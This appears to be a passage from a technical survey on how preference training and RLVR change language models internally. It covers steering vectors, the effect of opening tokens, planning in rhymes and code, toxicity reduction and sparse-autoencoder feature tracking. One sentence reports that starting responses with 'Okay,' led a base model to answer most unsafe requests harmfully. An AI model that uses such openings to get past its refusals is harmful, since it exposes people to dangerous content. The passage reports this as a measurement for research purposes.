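Σ_j a_j (v_j + c) = Σ_j a_j v_j + c.

The head passes on the same c regardless of the text, apart from the effects of rescaling. In the image models that Meral and colleagues studied, the shift instead worked largely by changing what the model attended to.

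Like the last-layer vector, the next-to-last-layer vector made "To" more likely at the start of a response. In a case study, it also promoted words for procedures, such as "calculations" in place of "solution", and symbols that start a new line or a comment in code. This vector is closer to a whole-output change because it produces all these effects and they can occur anywhere in a response, but many of them still look like preferences for certain words. In Llama, it kept about 70% of its gain when it bypassed attention, and no single attention head accounted for the rest.

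The best single layers were earlier in the network, in the middle for Qwen and in the first third for Llama. The team found that an early vector did not turn into the vector that training finds at a later layer. One layer later, the shift it caused was still nearly the same for every token, but as it moved through the network it varied more from token to token and became almost perpendicular to the vectors for later layers.

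The vectors from all the earlier layers produced similar average shifts at Qwen's final layer, with cosine similarities of at least 0.75 to one another, but these shifts had a similarity of only about 0.21 to the last-layer vector. The earlier vectors therefore have an effect that the last-layer vector doesn't reproduce. How the middle-layer vectors work is still unknown, and some of their benefit could also come from better opening words.

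A vector can also fail for reasons unrelated to what the model represents. At two neighboring layers near the end of Qwen, accuracy was only about 21. The team traced this to a step that rescales activations at the start of the next layer. Adding the vector after that step recovered most of the lost accuracy.

### Why an opening can improve everything after it

The word "To" contains no mathematics, so it can only raise accuracy by changing what the model writes next. If c is the opening of a response and y is the rest, then

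π(c, y | x) = π(c | x) · π(y | x, c).

Training that changes only the opening words, as in the "In short," example, raises π(c | x) for a good opening c and leaves π(y | x, c) unchanged.

In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) raised the Olmo 3 7B base model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, from 42% to 78% by starting its answers with two tokens. The first was a period followed by two line breaks, and the second was "Okay". A version trained by reinforcement learning scored 75%. In the team's own training runs, reinforcement learning raised the probability of the two-token opening from 14% to 65%. The base model also matched the trained model's accuracy when it continued from openings that the trained model had written.

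The opening word gets its effect from training data. "Okay" begins 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces in the late phase of Olmo's base training. The team replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout that data and repeated a shortened version of the phase. In the resulting model, starting responses with "Chicken" gave 37.2% accuracy, close to the 38.3% that "Okay" gave in the same model. "Chicken" gave only 2.4% in a model trained on the unedited data.

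A good opening also changes the model's internal state. After "Okay", its activations became more similar to those it computes when reading reasoning traces. Phrases for checking the work appeared in 97% of responses that began with "Okay", compared with 5% of those that began with "To". Inserting "Okay" at the start of the first or second paragraph raised accuracy from 38% to about 70%, and the shift in activations lasted. When "Okay" was inserted at the start of the third paragraph or later, the shift soon faded and accuracy fell to between 23% and 30%.

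A change to a few tokens can put the model into an internal state that lasts for much of the response, so comparing two models' activations fairly requires giving both models the same text.

Openings also matter outside mathematics, as Qi and colleagues showed for refusals. When Wang and colleagues gave the Olmo base model unsafe requests, 42.4% of its responses were harmful if they began with "Okay,", compared with 0.2% if the period and line breaks came before "Okay".

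An opening accounts for more of the gain in some models than in others. None of the openings that Wang and colleagues tested on Llama 3.1 8B was effective. In the AIME experiments by Zhang and colleagues, starting with "Alright" recovered 35% of the gain from reinforcement learning. Using the trained model's choices later in the response added another 5.2 percentage points, more than half the total gain. The difficulty of AIME probably doesn't fully explain why the opening didn't recover more, because Wang and colleagues matched a trained Qwen3-14B model on AIME 2024 with the opening "Alright,". The two studies differed in model size, training data and limits on response length.

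*Well Begun, Half Done* (2025) finds that openings from correct answers improve the reasoning that follows, while openings from incorrect answers make it worse. Longer openings may also contain part of the solution, so this result is weaker evidence about the effect of single words.

### How the model keeps using the first token

An opening can affect later text through the words that come right after it, and later positions can also attend to it directly. In *Beyond the Opening*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) separated these two routes in three reasoning models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, a larger model. They measured reasoning length, which often changed a lot while accuracy changed little.

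The team took the first 200 tokens of a response, replaced only the first one, and had the model write the rest. In the smallest model, changing "Okay" or "Alright" to "To" cut the average remaining length on grade-school math problems from 1,461 tokens to 419. The other 199 tokens were unchanged, so they can't account for the entire effect. On coding problems, similar replacements shortened the rest by only 5% to 13%.

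Keeping those 199 tokens fixed doesn't keep their activations fixed, because each of them can attend to the first token. The team compared next-token probabilities under different first tokens and found that a tenth of positions accounted for roughly 69% to 82% of the total divergence. When they blocked attention to the first token at the most sensitive positions, the difference in length between responses starting with "Okay" and "First" shrank by 51% to 96%. Blocking it at every third position had less effect, despite covering more positions. A few later positions therefore carried much of the first token's influence forward, partly by attending to it directly.

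### Where a change is visible, made and carried forward

A change made inside the model can be visible mainly in a few tokens and affect the rest of the response through the chosen words. For example, the last-layer vector in Qwen2.5-Math-7B acts on the logits at every position, but its effect is visible mainly at the first token. Because the vector is added after the last layer, it doesn't change any activations that later positions can attend to. Its effect can carry forward only through the chosen words, from which the model then computes new activations.

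The whole-output explanation instead predicts that training changes the state the model computes from the question. In the salt and ice example, this change would be visible wherever the state influenced an undecided word choice, perhaps at only a few positions. Later positions could attend to the state directly, so its effect wouldn't depend entirely on the words already written.

Comparing next-token probabilities on the same text shows at which tokens the model's predictions changed. Training only a steering vector helps identify where in the model a change would be enough to produce the improvement. Cross-sampling measures how much of the improvement can come from the chosen tokens, but separating their contribution from that of internal states requires swapping activations as well as text.

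## Whether preference-trained models settle the response in advance

A representation that improves a whole response might be a plan for it. While processing the question about salt and ice, a trained model might already represent the example of salted roads as the ending of its response, and this might shape the earlier sentences so that they lead up to it. If preference training made models better at planning like this, it would be a clear case of training improving the response as a whole.

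In December 2022, Neel Nanda began publishing *200 COP in MI*, a series of open problems in mechanistic interpretability (the study of what networks compute internally). One of the problems is to find circuits corresponding to longer-term planning in models trained with RLHF. Researchers have since found planning in several models, mostly over short distances, but the main studies don't separate the effect of RLHF from that of supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

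### What counts as a plan

A testable definition of settling a response in advance is that information about later text is present in the activations early, and that changing this information changes the later text.

The second part matters because a probe can predict text that the model didn't plan. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that only counts 0, 2, 4, 6. A probe could easily predict its output several steps ahead, but producing that output takes no planning.

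They also add a stricter condition. An internal representation of a later word must cause the model to write that word, which they call forward planning, and shape the words before it, which they call backward planning. A model might complete "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant". If a representation of "accountant" raises the probability of "an" over "a", the model is choosing an earlier word to suit a later one. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", by contrast, removing an early representation of "Austin" might change the last word, but the model would write "is" either way.

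Preference training could change whole responses without making the model plan them. For example, an internal state that keeps every sentence plain affects the whole response but contains no information about how the response will end. Failing to find plans in a preference-trained model therefore wouldn't support the token-local explanation. Evidence of planning wouldn't be enough to establish the whole-output explanation either, because the base model might plan just as well.

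### Responses that share a skeleton

The best-known evidence that RLHF leads to planning comes from models of the Llama 2 generation. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared the base models Llama 2 and OLMo with versions trained by RLHF. The RLHF models were worse at predicting text from other sources, including the kind of chat data used to train such models, and further training on that text didn't close the gap. But when they continued their own responses, their top token had an average probability of nearly 90%, compared with well below 70% for the base models.

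The team then drew 100 responses to each of 80 short prompts. RLHF models normally produce less varied text, so the team sampled more freely from them to make the comparison fairer. In the 70-billion-parameter models, about 44% of the four-token sequences in the RLHF responses were distinct, compared with 49% for the base model. Without this adjustment, the base model's figure would have been 81%.

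Even so, the most common ten-token sequence for a prompt appeared in 60% of the RLHF model's responses on average, almost twice the base model's rate. About a quarter of the responses shared a 25-token sequence, roughly a sentence.

To see where the shared passages occurred, Li and colleagues lined up the responses with software that biologists use to compare DNA and protein sequences. They defined an anchor span as a passage of at least 30 characters that occurs at the same place in the alignment in at least 20% of responses. When asked about the differences between Python and JavaScript, the RLHF model wrote responses that mostly contained the same anchor spans in the same order, with different text in between. The base model's responses had no such structure in the examples the team shows. Across all prompts, the RLHF responses overlapped most near the beginning and the end.

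Li and colleagues suggest that the anchor spans work as an implicit blueprint. They argue that the risk of error builds up over a long response. If each token had a 1% chance of derailing the response, a 300-token response would have only a 5% chance of avoiding every error. A model that keeps returning to familiar passages reduces its uncertainty about what comes later, which makes a long response easier to plan. They expect the same pattern from other methods that train models to act toward goals.

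They also looked for information about later tokens inside the 7-billion-parameter models. They trained linear probes on activations from layer 28 of 32 to predict the token one, two or three positions after the next one. The probes were more accurate on the RLHF model's own text than on the base model's.

### Predictable text or planned text

Li and colleagues themselves give a simpler explanation for the probe result, which is that RLHF models write more predictable text. If a model ends most responses with "I hope this helps!", a probe that reads its state after "I" will often predict "helps" correctly. The probe would do better on the RLHF model than on a base model, whose text is more varied, even if both models represented upcoming text equally well.

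Matching the overall variety of the text doesn't remove this problem. The RLHF responses varied mostly in the text between the anchor spans, so the spans themselves remained very predictable. Even when the base model continued text made of its own most likely tokens, it was less confident than an RLHF model of roughly equal variety. Low variety therefore doesn't fully explain the RLHF model's confidence, but a model can be confident about the next token without representing anything beyond it.

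The probes also predict only a few tokens ahead. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, trained similar probes on ordinary text in three newer models. Accuracy fell steadily with distance, and at eight tokens ahead the probes did no better than a guess based on how common each token is. Anchor spans can be several sentences apart, so a probe that works three tokens ahead provides little evidence about whether the model has settled on the next span.

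The anchor spans do not require a plan either. They show that the prompt largely determines what the model will write, but the model can attend to the prompt at every position, so it need not work out the response in advance. The same question tends to raise the same topics. A response about Python and JavaScript will probably discuss typing whatever the previous paragraph covered, and a model that gives high probability to particular phrasings will introduce the topic in the same words each time.

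Li and colleagues compared base models only with finished RLHF models, so SFT could have produced some or all of the shared structure. They also didn't change any activations to test their hypothesis. Their study is good evidence that post-training made responses more uniform, but weak evidence that RLHF made models plan.

Similar doubts apply to *Emergent response planning in LLMs* (Dong et al., 2025). According to Hanna and Ameisen, the team had models write stories and found that probes on the prompt's activations could predict attributes of the story before the model began writing. Dong and colleagues treated this as planning.

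Hanna and Ameisen ran a version of the experiment. They gave models the first sentence of a story and asked for a second sentence that introduced a new animal. They used a small network to predict, from the activations at the end of the prompt, which of the four most common animals the model would choose. For the tuned version of Llama 3 8B, the network reached an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that balances missed cases against false alarms) of 0.6 to 0.7 at nearly every layer. Its score was close to 0.6 for two of the Qwen3 models and below 0.5 for the others.

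To test whether the model used this information, the replication replaced all the activations at the last prompt token with those from a prompt that led to a different animal. It presents the experiment as evidence against equating successful probing with planning. The animal may depend on the rest of the prompt, which remains available after the swap. Since the replication used tuned models, it also can't show whether RLHF affected how early the choice of animal becomes readable.

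### Rhymes as a test of planning

Rhyming couplets make planning easier to test because the second line has to end on a particular sound, and a good line leads up to that ending. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used couplets to study Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025, and *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) describes their study in detail. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead. The middle of the line changed along with its ending, so the case meets both conditions for planning.

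Maar and colleagues point out that this evidence consists of a few persuasive examples from one closed model. The study also doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF, because it examined a finished chat model but not its base version.

Ma and Rui trained probes on open models to predict a couplet's rhyming word from activations at the line break. The probes worked better in larger models in all three families tested. They then replaced the activations at the line break with those from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma 3 27B, the model switched to the new rhyme in up to 63% of samples. In Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, the swap had almost no effect, even though probes could read the rhyme there. These two models relied throughout on the last word of the first line. Probes alone can therefore mislead, because they can detect information that the model barely uses. The study doesn't show what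 RLHF contributed, since it varied model family and size but not training stage.

Relying on that last word may not count as planning. If the model uses "fright" from the first line when it reaches the rhyme, it needn't have selected "night" in advance. An effect on the words before the rhyme would show planning.

Maar and colleagues looked for such an effect in 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They used averaged steering vectors, computed from the difference between first lines with two different rhymes, and added them only at one token at the end of the first line. In one example, Gemma 2 9B continued "Soaring above" with "where true joy will sing" without steering, and with "bathed in a golden light" when they added a vector for the sound "-ight".

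They then removed the first line and the final word, and had the model fill in that word again. If the rest of the line leads up to a rhyme, the model should produce the right sound more often than chance even without the first line. This held for all 23 models, and lines written under steering led to the new rhyme about as well as ordinary lines led to the original one.

Hanna and Ameisen found weaker evidence of planning with a different measure. When they changed the rhyme features at the end of the first line in tuned Qwen3 models, the larger models switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases. However, the words leading up to the new rhyme made it no more likely than the original words did. These models represented the rhyme in advance (forward planning) but showed little sign of choosing earlier words to lead to it (backward planning). In a minority of couplets, the largest model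 analyzed this way, with 14 billion parameters, did seem to prepare a short phrase, such as "in the night", a few words before the rhyme.

### An internal plan that changes few words

Maar and colleagues traced how the rhyme information reaches later text in the tuned version of Gemma 2 9B. Two attention heads attend to the end of the first line from every position in the second. In four examples, transferring only these heads' outputs from a steered run recovered 59% to 93% of the steering's effect on the choice between two continuations. The heads made a large difference only at certain positions, usually toward the end of the second line. The planned rhyme is therefore one observed case in which a shared internal state changes only a few tokens.

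A small experiment with Gemma 3 27B separates the effect of an internal state from the effect of the words it produces. The model read that there had been 7 keys and 4 were lost, and had to complete "Now there". It normally writes "are 3". A vector for the answer "1", added at the question mark, made it write "is" in 93% of samples and "1" in 58%. Without the vector, but with "is" added to the prompt, the model never wrote "1". The word "is" therefore can't explain the changed answer, so the internal state must have influenced the number more directly.

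That prompt was unusually responsive. Steering produced "1" only 9% of the time across the test questions whose correct answer was 3. The experiment shows that such an internal route exists, but not that it is common or that preference training strengthens it.

### Base and tuned models compared

Maar and colleagues tested nearly all their models in both base and instruction-tuned versions. The tuned versions rhymed more reliably and generally scored higher on the measures of planning, so they suggest that typical post-training may strengthen planning. Base models also wrote lines that led up to a rhyme, so post-training didn't create this ability. Even the less common ability to carry information about the rhyme at the line break appeared in both versions of Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

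The strengthening is harder to interpret because all the rhyme-planning measures rise with the ability to rhyme. The prompt begins with "A rhyming couplet:", which a tuned model may be more likely to follow as an instruction. A base model that doesn't follow it has no rhyme to plan, so it would score lower even if it were equally good at planning.

For their second task, the team used questions whose answers need either "a" or "an", rather than rhymes. They steered the model toward a different answer before it had written the article. In both base and tuned models, the article changed to match the new answer. Steering had a stronger effect in tuned models on open questions, such as which large mammal is endangered, but there was no clear pattern on questions with one obvious answer. Neither task separates the effect of RLHF from that of the rest of post-training.

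In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) compared the base and tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B on short programming tasks. They counted a feature as planning if it promoted a token that appeared later in the program and if suppressing the feature early changed the next token and the tokens in between, and removed the later token. They called it improvisation when a feature for a later token mattered only immediately before that token.

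Of 60 tasks that the tuned model solved, 24 could be classified. The tuned model planned in 13 of these and improvised in 11. The base model solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. If its six failures had been distributed at random among the 24 tasks, there would have been only about a 1% chance that all six were planning tasks.

This doesn't show that tuning improved planning in particular. The team selected tasks that the tuned model solved, so the base model could only match it or do worse, and the planning tasks may have been harder.

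The individual cases are more informative. One task was to write a program that computes tetrahedral numbers, given by n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6. Both the base and tuned models had features that promoted the "2" in this formula well before it appeared. The base model also had features for a minus sign, which belonged to a wrong formula. When researchers suppressed those features, the base model wrote the correct formula. In another task, the program had to arrange digits into the largest possible number. The tuned model planned to sort them, while the base model planned to use "max" and failed.

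Nainani and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning refines planning rather than creating it. Their two cases fit this conclusion well, since the base model in the first needed only to drop a competing plan. But their sparse autoencoders, trained on the base model, could miss a planning feature that exists only after tuning. They also compared only one pair of small models, and the tuned model's advantage again can't be attributed to RLHF.

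On the carrot couplet, the tuned Gemma 2 2B wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", and Nainani and colleagues found no sign that it had planned the word "habit". Features for "habit" mattered only at the last word. Maar and colleagues found rhyme planning in models half that size, but they were looking for a planned sound rather than a planned word. Their attempts to steer toward one specific word worked much less well, shifting its probability by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B. Small models may settle on a rhyme sound early without choosing the word until late.

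### Whether reward encourages planning

In theory, reinforcement learning should encourage planning. During base training, the model predicts each token of an existing text and then receives the correct one. If it predicts "a" where the text has "an", the next prediction still starts from "an", so the mistake doesn't affect later predictions. In reinforcement learning, the model has to continue from its own "a", and a poor continuation lowers the reward. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models trained this way may face more pressure to plan. By the same reasoning, DPO should add less pressure, since the model doesn't generate responses during DPO training.

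But the policy gradient favors words that lead to good endings whether or not the model represents those endings. If responses that begin "There are three main differences" tend to score well, that opening becomes more likely, even if the model represents none of the differences when it writes "three". During training, the information about what follows an opening can come from the sampled responses and their scores. The same process could also produce anchor spans, since passages that have reliably led to high scores would become more common.

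Hanna and Ameisen's results suggest that any pressure to plan has had limited effect so far. All the Qwen3 models in their main experiments had gone through post-training, yet even the 14-billion-parameter model rarely planned more than one token ahead. Since planning increased with model size in their tests, much larger models may well plan more.

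## Which internal features change, and whether any are new

If preference training changes an internal state that a model uses throughout its responses, that state might represent the answer's quality, a style raters like, or the avoidance of something they dislike. Studies of preference-trained models have mostly found style and avoidance, and little that clearly represents quality. However, quality would also be harder to recognize in a model's activations than swearing or bullet points.

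It is also unclear whether training creates new features or only changes how much the model uses the ones it already has. The most detailed evidence comes from RLVR on mathematics and from comparisons of base and chat models, and neither isolates the effect of human preferences.

### Avoiding toxic language

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, traced how DPO makes GPT-2 medium, a small base model, less toxic. Much of their analysis concerns the MLP in each layer, whose output is a sum:

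MLP(x) = Σ_i g(k_i · x) · v_i.

Here x is the residual-stream vector, and g is a function that stays close to zero when its input is well below zero. The key vector k_i determines when and how strongly the MLP adds the value vector v_i. The team trained a probe to recognize toxic comments and searched for value vectors that pointed in a similar direction to the probe. Many of these promoted swear words or insults. Subtracting one of them at the last layer lowered the average toxicity of the model's text, as scored by an automatic tool, from 0.453 to 0.305.

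GPT-2 itself wrote the pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations used for DPO, with an added classifier pushing it toward toxicity for the rejected ones. No people compared the texts. Training lowered the toxicity score to 0.208, but the toxic value vectors barely changed. Instead, the residual stream shifted in a consistent direction before reaching those vectors. It then matched their key vectors less well, so the model added the toxic vectors less strongly.

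The shift came from tiny changes to many value vectors in earlier layers. Lee and colleagues call this shift an offset, and ask whether training only the model's bias terms could reproduce it. That would be much like training steering vectors. The visible effect can still be a change to a single word. After "So I'm starting to think she's full of", the original model's most likely next token was a swear word, and the trained model's was "it".

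To check that the model could still produce toxic text, the team multiplied seven toxic key vectors in the trained model by ten. Toxicity rose to 0.458, about its level before DPO. This confirms that DPO left the ability in place. It is weaker evidence that DPO worked by suppressing those vectors, because a tenfold boost might produce toxic text regardless of what training had done.

*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) tests that explanation more directly by giving only the toxic neurons (pairs of key and value vectors) in pretrained models the activations they have after DPO. This produced between 2.5% and 24% of DPO's full reduction in toxicity, depending on the model, so most of the reduction came from other parts of the network.

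### Looking for the reward inside the model

Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, looked for traces of the reward itself. They define a "learned feedback pattern" as any change in activations that comes from training and raises the score of the model's output.

One task used PPO to train three models with 70 to 160 million parameters to continue film reviews in a positive tone. The reward was the sum of human ratings for individual words, such as 3.1 for "great" and −2.5 for "bad", scaled and then capped. This real reward resembles the toy model's counting reward, since each text gets one score, but that score is a sum over words.

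The team trained sparse autoencoders on the five MLP layers that had changed most, and trained probes to estimate each word's reward from the resulting features. The estimates had the right sign for 76% to 82% of positive words and 84% to 92% of negative ones, but they hardly tracked the size of the reward. The rank correlation was 0.09 for the largest model; for the other two, it was lower and not statistically significant. In one model, the probe gave "precious" a negative value, although its reward in training was 2.7.

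To test causation, the team switched off the features that GPT-4 had judged relevant to the task. The average reward fell from 2.07 to 1.96 in one model and from 1.95 to 1.69 in another, and stayed at 1.43 in the third. All three models kept most of their reward without these features. Either the probes and GPT-4 missed the important features, or training changed something other than a few features for positive sentiment.

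Marks and colleagues also used DPO to train models on HH-RLHF and on a dataset that prefers toxic responses. For these models, the probes only had to classify activations as positive or negative, and they were at least 99.8% accurate. This is weak evidence about what training changed, because a base model can probably also tell a harmless text from a harmful rewrite of it, and the main results don't include the same probes on the models before DPO.

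### Political neutrality in Llama 3.1

Avoidance can also mean not taking sides. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) compared the base and Instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Meta produced the Instruct version with several rounds of SFT, rejection sampling (generating several responses and keeping the best) and DPO, so the differences don't come from preference training alone.

Earlier work trained a probe on 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress and found a direction at layer 18 of the Instruct model that separates Republican from Democratic text. Tam gave the base and Instruct models 84 unfinished sentences, such as "Abortion access in America should be", and measured where their activations fell along that direction. The Instruct model's scores covered a narrower range, from −0.01 to 0.39, compared with −0.50 to 1.25 for the base model. The responses differed in a similar way. When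 asked to continue a sentence about the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, the base model wrote in the Foundation's voice, while the Instruct model described the organization and listed its positions.

Tam concludes that training compressed the partisan signal without erasing it. However, the probe was derived from the Instruct model, and Tam acknowledges that the base model's scores along the same direction may not measure partisanship. Some of the apparent compression could therefore arise because the direction represents something else in the base model.

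Tam also trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from the tweets and identified five features with recognizable political content, including progressive advocacy and attacks on President Biden. These features were active on a few of the 84 prompts in the base model and on none in the Instruct model. The Instruct model also used fewer features across all the prompts, 244 compared with the base model's 706.

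On 83 of the 84 prompts, the feature that contributed most to the Instruct model's partisan score was one for formal, structured text with numbered points and cited statistics. It counted as Republican only because Republicans had written most of the tweets in that format. The model computes this style feature from the prompt, before writing any of its response, which is roughly what the whole-output explanation predicts. The result would be stronger if Tam had switched the feature off and shown that the responses lost their structure.

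Tam ran a causal test on the political features, adding one feature's direction at a time to layer 18 during generation. When Tam added the feature for attacks on Biden, the base model called federal diversity programs "a joke", while the Instruct model still described them neutrally. Tam takes this to mean that training severed the connection between political features and the output.

"Weakened" would be a safer word, because Tam mentions earlier experiments in which pushing the Instruct model along the full partisan direction did reverse its stance. At the same strength, a push along that direction moves the partisan score about eight times as far as a push along the anti-Biden feature, so the single-feature pushes may have been too small. Tam also judges the effect on the text from examples and gives no overall score.

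### Style as a route to a lower preference loss

In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) froze a model and let training act only through features they could inspect, rather than searching a trained model for changed features.

The experiments used the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, with a small trainable network, called an adapter, added at one layer. At each token, the adapter reads the residual stream and raises or lowers some of the features of a sparse autoencoder. It changed an average of 95 features per token in the smaller model and 58 in the larger one. The adapter was trained on UltraFeedback, a dataset of preferences from AI models, using the SimPO loss. SimPO is related to DPO, but it averages a response's log-probability over its length and uses no reference model, so it doesn't explicitly limit how far the model can move from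 its starting point.

The team used a language model to sort features by their descriptions. Style features concern matters such as punctuation, lists and markup, and alignment features concern matters such as honesty, safety and ethics. The team then switched off the adapter's changes to one group at a time. The table shows the preference loss, where lower is better.

| Changes the adapter can make | Loss, 2B model | Loss, 9B model |
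|---|---|---|
| None | 6.99 | 6.09 |
| All features | 2.58 | 2.46 |
| All except alignment features | 2.63 | 2.67 |
| All except style features | 5.12 | 3.21 |
| All except both groups | 5.45 | 4.10 |

Without the changes to style features, the 2B model lost 58% of its improvement and the 9B model lost 21%. Without the changes to alignment features, they lost 1% and 6%. The adapter relied far more on style features than on alignment features such as honesty, which fits the earlier finding that headings, lists and bold text raise a response's win rate. But the larger model kept more than half of its improvement without either set of changes, and it isn't clear what the remaining features represent. The sorting of features into groups is also imperfect, since the language model's labels agreed only moderately to well with people's.

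The adapter reproduced the effect of preference training on the loss but made the responses much worse. The 9B model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 34.7% to 0.2%, and its accuracy on grade-school math problems fell from 75.7% to zero. A public version of the same model, fully trained with SimPO, had a slightly higher loss of 2.74 and solved 77.8% of those problems. So two models can reach a similar preference loss through very different changes. The experiment is good evidence that changing style is an easy way to lower this loss, but much weaker evidence that ordinary preference training improves responses that way.

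When Ferrao and colleagues retrained the adapter without access to style features, the 9B model's win rate recovered only to 5.6%, so the style changes caused some of the damage but not most of it. They suspect that a KL penalty would have kept the adapter from pushing features to such extremes.

In one of their side results, fixed steering vectors reduced the preference loss less than the adapter, whose changes depend on the text. *DSPA* (2026), another method for aligning models through sparse features, also selects its changes based on the prompt. One constant shift at one layer may not be enough for a mixed preference dataset.

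### One dictionary for thirteen checkpoints

Comparing only the start and end of training can't show when a feature changed. Following a feature across checkpoints is difficult because a sparse autoencoder numbers its features arbitrarily. If researchers train a separate one for each checkpoint, feature 100 in one is unrelated to feature 100 in the next. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) avoid this with a method called Fixed-SAE Track. They pool activations from all the checkpoints, train one autoencoder on them and freeze it, so each feature is the same direction throughout.

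Their evidence comes from RLVR on mathematics. The main model was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which they call the base model although it was already instruction-tuned. A response earned a reward only if its answer was correct and appeared inside a specified pair of tags or a box. They saved 13 checkpoints over 600 training steps and collected activations at the last token of the prompt, at layer 27 of 28. The autoencoder had 12,288 features, with 32 active at a time.

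For each feature f, they measured the drift

Δ_f = (mean activation at the last checkpoint) − (mean activation at the start).

Only about ten features changed substantially. Those that grew stronger responded to arithmetic operators, the edges of formulas, paragraph breaks and the starts of new steps. Those that grew weaker responded to the objects and units in a problem and to connecting text. The largest drift at layer 27 was more than four times the largest at layers 6 and 13, so training changed the model mostly near its output. About 86% of the total strengthening happened in the first 50 training steps, although Du and colleagues call the change gradual.

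The same kinds of features also grew stronger in models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. Four reinforcement learning algorithms produced similar but far from identical changes, with an average correlation of 0.42.

### More right answers, or more answers in the right format

To test whether these features cause the improvement, the team added the directions of the strengthened features to the original model:

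x′ = x + α · Σ_f d_f,

where d_f is the direction of feature f and α sets the strength. The sum is the same for every prompt, so this is a steering vector built from features that people can interpret. The team measured accuracy in two ways. Strict accuracy requires a correct answer in the wrapper, as the reward did, and lenient accuracy accepts a correct answer in any format.

| Model | Strict accuracy | Lenient accuracy | Responses with the wrapper |
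|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.050 | 0.275 | 0.092 |
| Steered, α = 5 | 0.075 | 0.250 | 0.317 |
| Steered, α = 10 | 0.192 | 0.333 | 0.600 |
| Steered, α = 15 | 0.117 | 0.200 | 0.467 |
| Steered, α = 20 | 0.000 | 0.008 | 0.033 |
| After training | 0.175 | 0.308 | 0.533 |

At the best strength, steering raised strict accuracy from 0.050 to 0.192, slightly above the trained model's 0.175. The abstract says that steering recovers around 80% of the gain, but by these scores it recovers 114%. Random directions didn't produce the same peak.

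The confidence intervals imply a test of about 120 problems. If so, the original model reached the right answer in 33 of them, the steered model in 40 and the trained model in 37. Chance could easily produce these differences. The number of correct answers that were also in the wrapper rose from 6 to 23 with steering and to 21 with training. In one example, the original model works out the correct answer, 7, but gets no credit because it leaves out the wrapper. The trained model does nearly the same arithmetic and includes the wrapper.

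In this run, training mainly taught the model to present its answers in the rewarded format. This result is hard to assign to either explanation because the steering vector acts at every position and promotes structure throughout the response, but the strict score depends on a few tokens around the answer. The team also added the vector close to the output, so it may have acted largely as a preference for certain tokens.

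Longer training improved more than formatting. The first run had leveled off because its learning rate had decayed. When the team trained for another 2,000 steps at a constant learning rate, lenient accuracy rose from 0.300 to 0.408. Nearly every response now included the wrapper, so strict accuracy was also 0.408. Studies of short training runs may therefore overstate how much of RLVR's effect is formatting.

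Du and colleagues also searched for features involved in the reasoning itself. They looked for ones that were active in rare correct answers from the original model, responded more to hard problems than to trivial ones, grew stronger with training and stayed active late in a response. Removing this set from the trained model lowered lenient accuracy on grade-school problems from 0.358 to 0.242, while removing a set of formatting features changed it by less than 0.01. Removing the reasoning features didn't lower accuracy on general knowledge questions or logic puzzles, so they seem to support arithmetic in particular.

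Adding the same features to the original model raised accuracy by only 0.06, even when the team held them at a chosen level, compared with 0.34 from training. The trained model kept these features active throughout its response, whereas in the original model they faded. This looks more like a whole-output change than the formatting features do, because the model maintains and needs these features over many positions. The results also suggest a limit to steering, since the features are necessary but holding them at a constant level isn't sufficient.

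The two models were writing different text, however, and if the trained model writes clearer steps, those steps could themselves keep the features active.

### Whether the model learned anything it couldn't do before

A model might solve a problem after training because it gained a new ability, or because it now uses an old one more reliably. To tell these apart, Du and colleagues tested another model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. They found 29 grade-school problems that it solved after training but had got wrong before, when it always chose its most likely token. They then sampled 64 answers to each problem from the untrained model.

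| Samples per problem | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the 29 problems solved at least once | 0.235 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

The untrained model solved all 29 problems at least once. Its average success rate on a single attempt was 23.5%, too high for lucky guessing to be plausible. On these problems, training seems to have made the model choose a successful approach more often rather than teaching it one.

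Before training, adding worked examples to the prompt raised the model's accuracy on grade-school problems from 39.6% to 74.8%, nearly the 76.0% it reached after training without them. A prompt changes no weights, so the untrained model must already have had most of what it needed for these problems. On the harder MATH-500 problems, the examples raised accuracy from 36.0% to 45.2%, only about a third of the gain from training, which raised it to 61.4%. Training could therefore have taught the model more on the harder problems than on the easier ones.

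These tests measure abilities, but a model can improve through new features without solving any problem it couldn't solve before. For instance, it might develop a feature for checking units that makes it more reliable on familiar problems. The shared dictionary could in principle detect such a feature. The autoencoder's training data includes activations from the later checkpoints, so a new direction could get its own entry, which would be inactive at first and active later. The strongly changed features that Du and colleagues describe don't look new, since they mostly respond to ordinary formatting and content.

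However, the autoencoder failed to reconstruct about 52% of the variation in the activations at the start of training and 54% at the end, so a new feature could be hidden in the part it missed. The team also trained it only on activations from the last token of the prompt, then used it to interpret features on generated text. A feature that arises only while the model is carrying out a calculation might never have appeared in the autoencoder's training data.

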